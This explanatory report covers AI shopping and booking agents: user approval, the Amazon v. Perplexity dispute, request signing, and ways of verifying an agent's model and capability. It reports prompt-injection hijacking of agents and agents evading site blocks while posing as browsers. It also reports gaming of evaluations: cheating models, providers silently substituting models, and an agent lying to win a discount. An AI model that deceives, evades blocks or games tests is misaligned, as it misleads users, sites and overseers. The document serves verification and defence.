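Alice could approve every booking herself. The review page could still mislead her agent, but she would see "Hotel Miramar, 395 euros, premium package" before paying and could refuse. But her agent would have to wait for her, and if the last cheap room came up at three in the morning, she would lose it. If she signs a standing permission instead, the agent can take the room, but it can also book the premium package without asking her.

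The usual argument against asking people for constant approval is that they stop reading the requests. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", meaning users granting permission without proper review, and cite research on security staff who face too many alerts. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST warned of "consent exhaustion" at a FIDO conference in 2026. Dominic Forrest, the chief technology officer of iProov, said at the same event that some people now have more than a hundred agents working for them. If a hundred agents each asked for approval five times a day, their owner would have to answer five hundred requests a day. The argument is plausible, but the evidence here is expert warnings and an analogy with security work, not measurements of people approving agents' purchases.

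Many consumers seem wary of letting agents make purchases on their own. In a survey by the payments company NMI, cited by ABC Money, 60% worried that an agent would overspend and 58% that it would buy the wrong item. These figures don't show that approving each purchase would reduce mistakes.

There is better evidence that agents need supervision even when they stay within their limits. In the Microsoft negotiation tests, several capable models closed almost every sale at prices near the worst their users could accept. With a limit of 400 euros, Alice's agent might well pay 395 for a room it could have had for 340, and the credential provider would have no reason to object.

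Yet Alice might not catch this either, since she would see the room her agent chose but not the ones it left out. Aviv and colleagues describe an earlier study in which malicious content changed how an AP2-style shopping agent ranked products, despite the signed mandates. A user who approves the top result after such an attack signs a genuine mandate for the attacker's product. Approval works best against errors the user can see on the screen, such as a wrong date or an absurd price.

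Forrest argues that if an agent has access to its user's password or passkey, a service can't tell whether the person or the agent approved a purchase. iProov has released open-source software that asks for a live scan of the user's face. The company sells face verification, so it has an interest in this solution, but Forrest is right about shared logins. For most purchases, the better remedy is never to give the agent the login. FIDO's authentication group is trying to make this possible.

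Alice can combine the two. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and a request for approval when an action is unusual or sensitive. AP2's error message for vague mandates could serve the same purpose. Alice could let her agent book any refundable room under 350 euros and have it ask her about anything more expensive or non-refundable. A fraudster could still get the agent to book a refundable room at 349 euros, but Alice could cancel the booking when she saw it. This seems better than either extreme for a hotel room, though it would be too lax for buying a house and needlessly strict for buying a coffee.

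Alice should also make any decision herself if it can't be written as a rule. American Express plans to protect cardholders against an agent's errors if the agent is registered and has sent the company the cardholder's approved instructions. According to ABC Money, however, cardholders may not be able to claim if those instructions were subjective, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. If Alice tells her agent to book "somewhere nice" and it books a bad room, she will probably have to pay for it.

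## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether an agent must identify itself

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an AI assistant that did not identify itself. Suppose Alice has such an assistant buy a suitcase through her Amazon account. She has given it permission and Amazon gets paid, but Amazon may still want to know that software is using the account, and may want to refuse it access.

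### How the dispute began

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a court's description of how it works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then carries out those instructions in the account the user has logged in to. The visit comes from the user's own browser and computer, and that is how it appears to Amazon.

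A browser normally attaches a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, to its requests. Amazon's Agent Terms, which ConductAtlas reproduces, require every agent to include "Agent/" and its name in this string, and to stay away if Amazon asks it to. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

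Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, gave Amazon's version of events in a letter to Perplexity (Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*). In November 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store, presenting itself as Google Chrome.

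PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts the dispute based on Amazon's complaint. A Perplexity executive told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity marketed it as agentic. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October and sued four days later.

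Kaba argued that Comet put customers' data at risk, and cited security researchers who had hijacked its assistant to steal data. He also complained that Comet might not choose the best price and did not offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way. Perplexity replied that passwords stayed on the customer's device. It said of Amazon's motive, "They're more interested in serving you ads," in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Both companies may be right, since an assistant can be insecure and also hurt Amazon's advertising business.

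### The injunction

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a court can make before trial if the plaintiff seems likely to win. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and told it in writing to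 stop.

Perplexity's conduct looked similar. Its customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Chesney found this made no difference because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity. On that reasoning, even a correctly signed mandate from Alice would not protect the company whose agent she used, because a customer cannot give permission on Amazon's behalf.

### Who "accesses" a computer

The Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction on 4 August 2026 without deciding whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. The court concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's users had.

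The argument starts from the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. In law, "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, and the judges called it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Some person or company must therefore have accessed the computer.

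To decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon, the court looked at which computers communicated. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system itself. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer, and only the user's computer contacted Amazon. Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to trigger messages on Facebook.

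The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using an assistant without a site's permission were hacking, people who used one to shop might be committing a crime. The California law defines access more broadly, but the court decided that it too was aimed at the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

The judges were unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, including its claim that the Assistant might not find customers the best price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

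EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, called the decision legally and technically correct. The ruling is a sensible reading of a law against hacking, but it is a poor guide to when agents should identify themselves. Suppose a rival assistant does the same shopping in a browser on its maker's servers. Those servers would contact Amazon directly, so the maker might be the one accessing Amazon's computers. But Alice would get the same suitcase, and Amazon would have the same worries about fraud and security.

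### How narrow the ruling is

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They considered only the two hacking laws and the Assistant as described in the evidence. A company that controlled its agent more closely, or whose servers communicated with the site, might still count as accessing the site. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court ruled only on who was likely to win.

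A footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through the terms its users accept. Enforcing those terms could be effective. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but Ropes & Gray notes that a court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Customers can also face contract claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks in his comments on it where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. If Alice accepted terms that forbid unidentified agents, she may have broken them by using Comet, even though Perplexity decided how Comet presents itself.

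### Later steps in the case

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on what the servers did.

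At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet ruled on whether an agent must identify itself.

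On 20 September, the day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. The block shows that Amazon can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself, though Comet's update in August 2025 shows how quickly a developer can get around such a block.

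### Signing each request

Even if every agent followed Amazon's terms, the name in the user-agent string would prove very little, because anyone can type "Agent/TravelAgent" into it. Some companies, including Amazon, therefore publish the IP addresses their bots use, so that a site can check where a request came from. This check relies on the bot running in its company's data centre, so it doesn't work for Comet, whose requests come from customers' homes.

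Web Bot Auth replaces the self-declared name with a signature. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, proposed it in 2025, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force took it up. It builds on an existing standard for signing web requests.

The operator first generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed path on its own domain. Suppose Alice's travel company has done this, and its agent wants to read the hotel's page of room prices. Its request might carry these headers, the labelled lines that precede a request's content:

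| Header | Content in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `User-Agent` | `TravelAgent/1.4` | Gives a name, which anyone could copy |
| `Signature-Agent` | `https://travelco.example` | Shows where to find the operator's public key |
| `Signature-Input` | A list of the signed parts; created 10:00:00, expires 10:01:00; the key's identifier; the label `web-bot-auth` | Shows what the signature covers and for how long |
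| `Signature` | A long string of characters | Holds the signature itself |

The signed parts include the hotel's domain and the `Signature-Agent` line. The hotel's website checks the request as follows:

1. It reads the label and sees that the request uses Web Bot Auth.
2. It fetches the travel company's list of public keys from `travelco.example`, or uses a saved copy, and picks the key with the matching identifier.
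3. It puts the signed parts together again, using its own domain, and checks the signature against them.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired. If the request contains a random number used only once, the site can also check that it hasn't seen that number before.
5. It looks up its own policy for `travelco.example` and decides whether to send the page.

If someone copies the name "TravelAgent" but doesn't have the private key, step 3 fails. It also fails if a dishonest site saves the signature and tries to use it at the hotel, because the signature covers that site's domain, not the hotel's.

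The check has the same limits as one made through the Agent Name Service. A fraudster can pass it with his own domain, and it doesn't verify the user's permission or the agent's competence. It also can't detect an agent that sends no signature and presents itself as Chrome.

Comet would be harder to fit into this scheme than an agent in a data centre. If Perplexity put a private key into every copy of the browser, a user could extract it and sign anything with it. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there before the browser sent it, which would add a small delay.

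### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

A merchant that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain still has to decide how to treat the request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, addresses this for purchases. It uses the same kind of signed request, but the merchant looks up the agent's public key in a directory that Visa runs. Visa approves agents before listing them, so the merchant can rely on Visa's judgement of an operator it has never heard of.

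The signature also covers the particular page, and its label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, so a shop could let any approved agent look at suitcases but apply stricter checks at the checkout. Along with payment details, the agent can add signed information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer, for example to give Alice her usual discount. But the protocol also makes Visa an issuer that both sides have to accept, and an agent that Visa turns down may struggle to buy anything from shops that require the protocol.

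### How many agents identify themselves

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. The survey relied largely on what companies had made public, so an agent could disclose more than its documentation suggests. More agents may also sign their requests today, because the survey describes the end of 2025, before much of the work on agent payments.

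Websites do not seem to check much either. DataDome reported that agents using a false identity got through on roughly 80% of the sites it tested. DataDome sells bot detection, so it benefits from alarming figures. Letting an impostor through is also not always a failure, since a newspaper loses little when one reads a front page that is open to anyone. The result is worrying for sites that give well-known agents special treatment based on name alone. Those sites could require a signature first.

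### Should agents have to identify themselves?

The most obvious reason to require agents to identify themselves is accountability. If a faulty update makes an assistant order three suitcases instead of one, Amazon will see a rise in returns from customers who seem to have nothing in common. If the assistant had signed its requests, Amazon could trace the returns to the company that runs it and contact that company.

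Identification also helps to control fraud. A thief with stolen passwords may use software to log in and place orders, and that software can look much like Alice's assistant. A site that recognises legitimate assistants can scrutinise the remaining automated traffic more closely. When researchers find a way to hijack an assistant, as they did with Comet, the site can suspend it until its maker fixes the flaw, without locking out anyone else.

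The objection is that a site can use the same information to block competitors. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has tested a feature, Buy For Me, that buys from other companies' sites. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon used its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that bots should avoid, to tell AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay out. Amazon also earns money from advertisements that an agent has no reason to look at.

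Amazon's rules make this easy because they require agents both to identify themselves and to leave on request. In March 2026, Amazon extended both requirements to the software its sellers use. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* notes that the announcement gave no threshold or process for restricting an agent. An agent that identifies itself therefore has no assurance that Amazon will treat it fairly.

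Amazon compares assistants to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 feature, which ordered through Perplexity's own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because Alice is already Amazon's customer and the assistant uses her account for her. That is closer to sending a friend to the shop with a list. The shop may refuse to serve the friend, but most people would expect it to give a reason.

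Amazon comes close to Perplexity's position on this point in its own documentation. One of its bots, Amzn-User, fetches live information when a customer asks a question, and Amazon says the bot may not follow every instruction in a site's robots.txt file because a user can initiate its actions. Amazon can fairly reply that Amzn-User gives its name, and that looking up information is less risky than spending money from a customer's account. But Amazon still accepts that a real user's request can justify a bot going where a site has asked bots not to go.

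Tracking is less of a concern on Amazon, which already knows who Alice is once she logs in, than on sites she visits without an account. A signature that identifies only the travel company reveals little about her, since thousands of customers share it. If each customer's agent had its own permanent key, sites could track her as easily as they could with a reused decentralised identifier. A duty to identify should therefore cover the operator but not the user, unless she is logging in or paying anyway.

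Goldman warns that if sites can enforce any restriction they like, people could face legal trouble for not researching the rules of every site they visit. He also acknowledges that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors. He expects site owners to claim more of that power than they need.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating whether agents must identify themselves and whether sites may exclude them as a single question. A law could require agents to sign their requests when they log in or buy something, and also require large sites to have a legitimate reason for turning a signed agent away. The first requirement would be hard to enforce without the second, because an operator whose signed agent is blocked while a competitor's passes as a person using Chrome will be tempted to stop signing.

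Somebody would then have to decide which reasons are legitimate, and Amazon's complaints about Comet vary in strength. A known flaw that lets strangers steal customers' data seems a good reason to keep an assistant out until its maker fixes it, but failing to add a suitcase to Thursday's delivery doesn't seem like one, and Alice can decide for herself whether she minds.

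## Verifying what an agent can do: tests, attestation and capability credentials

A signed request can show the hotel which company runs the travel agent, but not whether the agent can get the booking dates right. An Agent Card doesn't help either, because the skills on it are self-declared. For better evidence, the hotel's agent can test the travel agent before accepting the booking, ask for attestation, which is signed evidence of the model and software that are running, or ask for a capability credential, in which an issuer vouches for the results of an earlier evaluation.

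### A test before the booking

Xu and Liu built a test of this kind into AgentDID, their system for authenticating agents with DIDs and VCs. After the hotel's agent checks the travel agent's credentials, it makes two more checks.

The first is a readiness probe, a small task with new contents each time. In the paper's example, the agent must summarise a text, get the current date with one tool, and compute the text's hash with another, all before a deadline. The hotel's software can check the hash exactly. In the prototype, a language model judges the rest by comparing the agent's answer with the tools' output. A correct answer shows that the agent is online, follows instructions and can use those tools. A slow answer suggests that it is overloaded.

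The second check detects an agent that has lost track of the conversation, for example because another copy took over halfway through. Each side converts the messages so far to a standard form and hashes them, and the travel agent signs and sends its hash. The hashes match only if both sides have the same messages. However, ordinary software computes the hash, so a match doesn't show that the travel agent's model has taken the messages into account.

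The prototype's agents ran on Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Plus, two of Alibaba's models, and their DIDs were on a test network of Ethereum, a public ledger. Xu and Liu ran between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once, a small trial for a system meant to serve millions of agents. The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds however many pairs were running, split roughly equally between credentials and the probe. The number of checks completed per second rose from 0.07 to 3.25, mainly because more pairs were working in parallel.

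More importantly, the experiments measured speed and cost, not how often the probe caught an agent that couldn't do its job. The paper's security proof doesn't establish this either, because it defines readiness as the behaviour the probe observes.

AgentDID lets the agent that sets the task choose its contents, so the hotel could write a more relevant probe, such as "A guest has booked two nights from 4 May and cancels on 2 May at 19:00. What does she owe?" A travel agent that gets this wrong shouldn't be booking rooms. But one right answer proves little, because the agent may have been lucky or passed the question to a better model.

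### How many tests are enough

If an agent fails a fraction *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the hotel wants to be 95% confident that the travel agent fails less than 1% of the time. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time passes *n* tasks with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the hotel needs enough tasks to bring this down to 0.05:

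*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The travel agent therefore has to pass 299 tasks without a single failure. Shorter tests rule out much less:

| Tasks passed, with no failures | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% or more |
| 20 | About 14% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

If the agent fails once, it needs 473 tasks instead of 299 to support the same claim.

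The 95% is the chance that the test catches an agent that fails 1% of the time, not the chance that an agent that passed is reliable. Such an agent still has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks. If it can retake the test with new tasks each time, it has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. An issuer should therefore record the failed attempts as well as the pass.

At the speed of AgentDID's probe, 299 tasks in a row would take more than half an hour. No hotel will spend that long testing an agent before accepting a two-night booking, so hotels have good reason to rely on a test someone else has already run.

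### When real bookings differ from the tests

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Both assumptions are easy to violate. If dates appear as "4 May" in all 299 tasks, the hotel will not discover that an agent misreads "04/05", and 299 passes will give it little more evidence about how the agent reads dates than one pass would.

Suppose instead that the tests cover only simple bookings, and the agent fails 0.5% of those. One real booking in ten is for a group that splits the bill, and the agent gets 30% of these wrong. Its overall failure rate is then about 3.5%, although the test correctly showed that it fails less than 1% of simple bookings. Testing more simple bookings would make the hotel more confident in the lower figure without revealing the failures on group bookings.

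Real models can also look nearly equal on one test but not on another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The models scored 44.6% and 42.9% respectively on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on the AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME has few problems, so the exact gap is uncertain.

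Fraudsters make the problem worse because they look for bookings the agent will get wrong, rather than sending a random sample. If the agent misreads one unusual cancellation clause in a thousand, a dishonest hotel that discovers the clause can put it in every contract.

The agent's provider can also cheat by recognising questions from a well-known benchmark and sending only those to its best model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Testers can make this harder by using new questions that look like ordinary bookings.

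### Proof of what is running

A test result applies only to the agent that took the test. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present a valid DID while running a compromised model.

Remote attestation can reveal this. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that protects a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The procedure, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out for a different use, would work like this for the travel agent:

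1. An auditor or the travel company publishes a hash of the approved software and settings.
2. The processor loads the agent into the TEE and computes a hash of what it has loaded. This hash is the "measurement".
3. The hotel's agent sends a new random number.
4. The processor puts the measurement and the number into a report and signs it with a key that belongs to the chip.
5. The hotel's software checks the signature using certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that the number is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the published hash.

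The report should also contain the public key that the agent uses in its conversation with the hotel. Otherwise the company could attest one machine and use another to talk to the hotel.

General standards for attestation already exist. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists an architecture that the IETF published in 2023 and a token format from 2025. In May 2026 the IETF was still drafting a common format for attestation results.

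Running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) seems to slow it only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI models, with and without a TEE. With 64 requests at once, the TEE cut throughput from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or just under 3%. With a single request, it cut throughput by 15%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64. A large model spread over many chips might slow down more than this small model on one chip.

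The bigger obstacles are organisational. The provider needs recent chips and has to offer the reports to outsiders, who in turn need a reliable list of correct hashes. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges. Researchers have already broken some TEEs. The BadRAM attack, for example, used tampered memory modules against AMD processors. Such attacks matter here because the hotel wants to check the travel company's honesty, and the travel company may own the machine and be able to open it up.

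Attestation shows what is running but not how well it works. Otsuka and colleagues note that a TEE will run whatever code it receives. An agent that confuses April and May can therefore still produce a valid attestation report. The measurement also covers only what the processor loaded at the start. If the agent later reads a web page with hidden instructions, the measurement stays the same.

The hash is useless to someone who doesn't know what software it identifies, and the travel company may want to keep its software secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which an auditor inspects the code in private and publishes the findings along with the code's hash. A hotel that later sees this hash in an attestation report knows the findings apply to the program it is dealing with.

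### When the model belongs to another company

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. The travel agent's software may run on the travel company's server and send each question to a model at OpenAI or Alibaba through an API, an interface for other companies' programs. Attesting the travel company's server then shows which program sends the questions and which model it requests, but not which model answers. Xu and Liu's prototype agents had this limitation because they reached the Qwen models through an API. To show which model answers, the provider would have to run the model in a TEE as well and pass on its own attestation report.

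A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model than the customer paid for, or with a compressed version of the right one. Zhang and colleagues looked for such substitutions among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without explaining where they get it. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three popular ones with eight models each.

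Their main method was fingerprinting. They sent each service a set of questions and looked for the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (a service's version of one model), the best match was the wrong model. At three more, it was the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official model's. Two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest answers and missed 5% of substitutions, so error probably doesn't explain most of the mismatches. But a fingerprint is only indirect evidence, and results for three unofficial resellers don't show whether or how often the official providers substitute models.

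Knowing which model a service runs may not be enough to predict how well it will perform. All three services passed as Gemini 2.5 Flash when they claimed to offer it, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 84% through Google's own API to about 37% through theirs. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

### Detecting a silent switch

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect from text alone whether a provider has substituted another model, and most failed against a determined provider. Asking the model for its name doesn't work, because the provider can instruct it to give another one. Classifiers trained to tell a model from its compressed version did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers also did no better when the provider used the compressed version for only a fifth of them.

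*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) made more progress on occasional substitution. Honest providers also change a model's output, for instance by choosing a different temperature or adding a system prompt. The researchers noticed that such settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that are very unlike the claimed model's.

The auditor collects answers from the API and scores them with its own copy of the claimed model. For each token in an answer, the copy gives a surprise value *s*, which is high if the model considered that token unlikely. It also gives *H*, the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*², the variance. The score for the whole answer is

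*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

The auditor then picks the temperature at which the *z* scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. For long answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor flagged the provider if more than 5 answers in 200 scored above 3.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest endpoints and flagged each at most 6.9% of the time. They also simulated providers that replaced a tenth of the answers with those of a substitute model. With 200 requests, the method caught these providers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on an AI chip. The most striking failure was with Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When this substitute ran on its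 developer's own platform and gave long answers, the method caught it at most 7% of the time.

The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights. Alibaba and Google publish the weights of their models in this study, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. The hotel can't easily run this audit itself, because it sees only the messages that the travel agent sends after adding its own instructions and tools. The travel company can run it, as the API's customer, but the hotel then has to trust the company to report the result truthfully.

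Xu and Liu propose a different check. Before signing a credential, the issuer asks the agent for a new text and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that only the model's owner can add but anyone can detect. This would work for secret models too, but only if their owners cooperate, and it was not tested in the AgentDID experiments. A dishonest agent could also get that one text from the claimed model and use a cheaper model for everything else.

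### Credentials for skills and tools

A capability credential saves the hotel from repeating somebody else's tests. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents present VCs for their skills and tools instead of describing them in their own words. The distributor of a skill (a package that enables an agent to do a certain job) signs the VC for that skill, and the provider of a tool signs the VC for that tool.

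Suppose the travel agent advertises a skill for booking hotels. Before the conversation starts, the hotel's agent would check who issued the skill's VC, which agent it is for, and whether it is still current. It would also check that the skill needs only permissions that the travel agent has. This last check would catch an agent whose booking skill requires making payments when its operator has allowed it only to search.

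Checking where a skill came from is worthwhile. Zou and colleagues cite an attack that involved more than 800 malicious skills, and a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of the skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. A distributor's signature shows that the agent has the skill package, but the hotel would still need test results, in the same VC or another, to know whether the agent can use it well.

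InterSAGE is also an untested design. Zou and colleagues call their work a "positioning paper" and leave performance measurements and detailed proofs to later publications.

### Proving that a test took place

AgentDID's sample capability credential contains test results, but anyone relying on it has to trust the issuer to have run the test honestly. One way to reduce this dependence, proposed in *Attestable Audits*, is to run a safety benchmark inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that users can verify the result while the company's model and the auditor's data stay secret.

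The other way is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Tobin South worked on this before he worked on delegation tokens. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, described a procedure in which the secret numbers are the model's weights:

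1. The company converts its model into a form suitable for proofs and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on the test questions.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that a model with those weights gave that answer to that question.
4. It publishes the proofs together. Anyone can check them and work out the score.
5. Later, a customer can pick any answer it has received and challenge the company to prove that the same weights produced it.

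The last step is necessary because a proof about one model doesn't show that the agent is using that model now. The customer doesn't have to challenge every answer. If the company uses a substitute model for one answer in ten, challenging 29 answers at random has about a 95% chance of exposing it, by the same calculation as for the 299 tests. The company must not know in advance which answers the customer will challenge.

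These proofs take a lot of computing time to produce. The largest language model in the 2024 study had only 250,000 weights, yet proving a single step took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took under three seconds. At that rate, the company would need almost ten days to prove 299 one-word answers one after another, and longer answers need a proof for every token.

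Newer systems are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of individual operations and leave some out, so a complete proof could take longer. *NanoZK* (2026) uses similar proofs to detect silent substitution. The provider commits publicly to its model's weights, and a customer can check each answer against that commitment. For now, TEEs are more practical for large models, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) likewise describes records made in TEEs as the less demanding alternative.

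Neither method improves a bad test. South and colleagues concede that a proven evaluation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Their proofs also cover only the model, so the travel agent's booking tools could still enter the wrong date in the form after the model has chosen the right one.

### What the score means

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. An issuer could honestly sign a credential with any of these figures. To a relying party that saw only one of them, the highest would make the model seem more than twenty times as capable as the lowest would.

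The same thing can happen with hotel bookings. If the travel agent gets a cheaper room by falsely claiming that Alice is a pensioner, it has completed the task under a rule that considers only the price, but failed under one that also requires honesty. The hotel would want the second rule, and Alice probably would too.

AgentDID's sample credential has no field for this. It gives a total score of 0.785 on the AgentBench benchmark, with the benchmark's version, a hash of the test data and a link to the full report. The total is the plain average of four scores, which range from 0.68 for operating a computer to 0.89 for lateral thinking. The hotel would care most about the 0.75 for using a shopping site. The full report might explain the scoring, but a program that only compares the total with a threshold won't read it.

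A more useful credential for the travel agent might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | What the hotel can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The travel agent's DID | That the credential belongs to this agent |
| Tested version | Hashes of the model, prompt and tools | That the agent is the one that took the test |
| Tasks | 299 bookings, a random sample from last year | That the test resembles its own bookings |
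| Result | No failures; first attempt | What failure rate the test rules out |
| Scoring rule | A wrong date, price or name is a failure, and so is any false statement | That "passed" means what the hotel would mean by it |
| Expiry | 31 December, or any change to the tested version | That the result still applies |

### When a credential should expire

An expiry date alone is not enough, because the travel company could rewrite the prompt an hour after the test. The new prompt could greatly change the agent's behaviour, as the personality files on Moltbook did. Revocation doesn't solve this either, since the issuer can't withdraw a credential over a change that nobody has reported.

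If the travel agent runs in a TEE, a better solution is for the hotel's software to compare the hashes in the credential with the attestation report. The credential then stops working as soon as something changes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes a similar comparison before each run, though so far only in a simulation without signed reports.

Under this strict rule, even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes its hash, so the agent would need a new credential although it almost certainly books rooms as well as before. The issuer could run a shorter test after small edits and the full one after a change of model. But 59 new tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates of 5% or more, and it can be hard to know in advance which edits are small. After adding a tool, the issuer needs to test the tasks that use it, and perhaps others, because a model with more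 tools has more ways to pick the wrong one.

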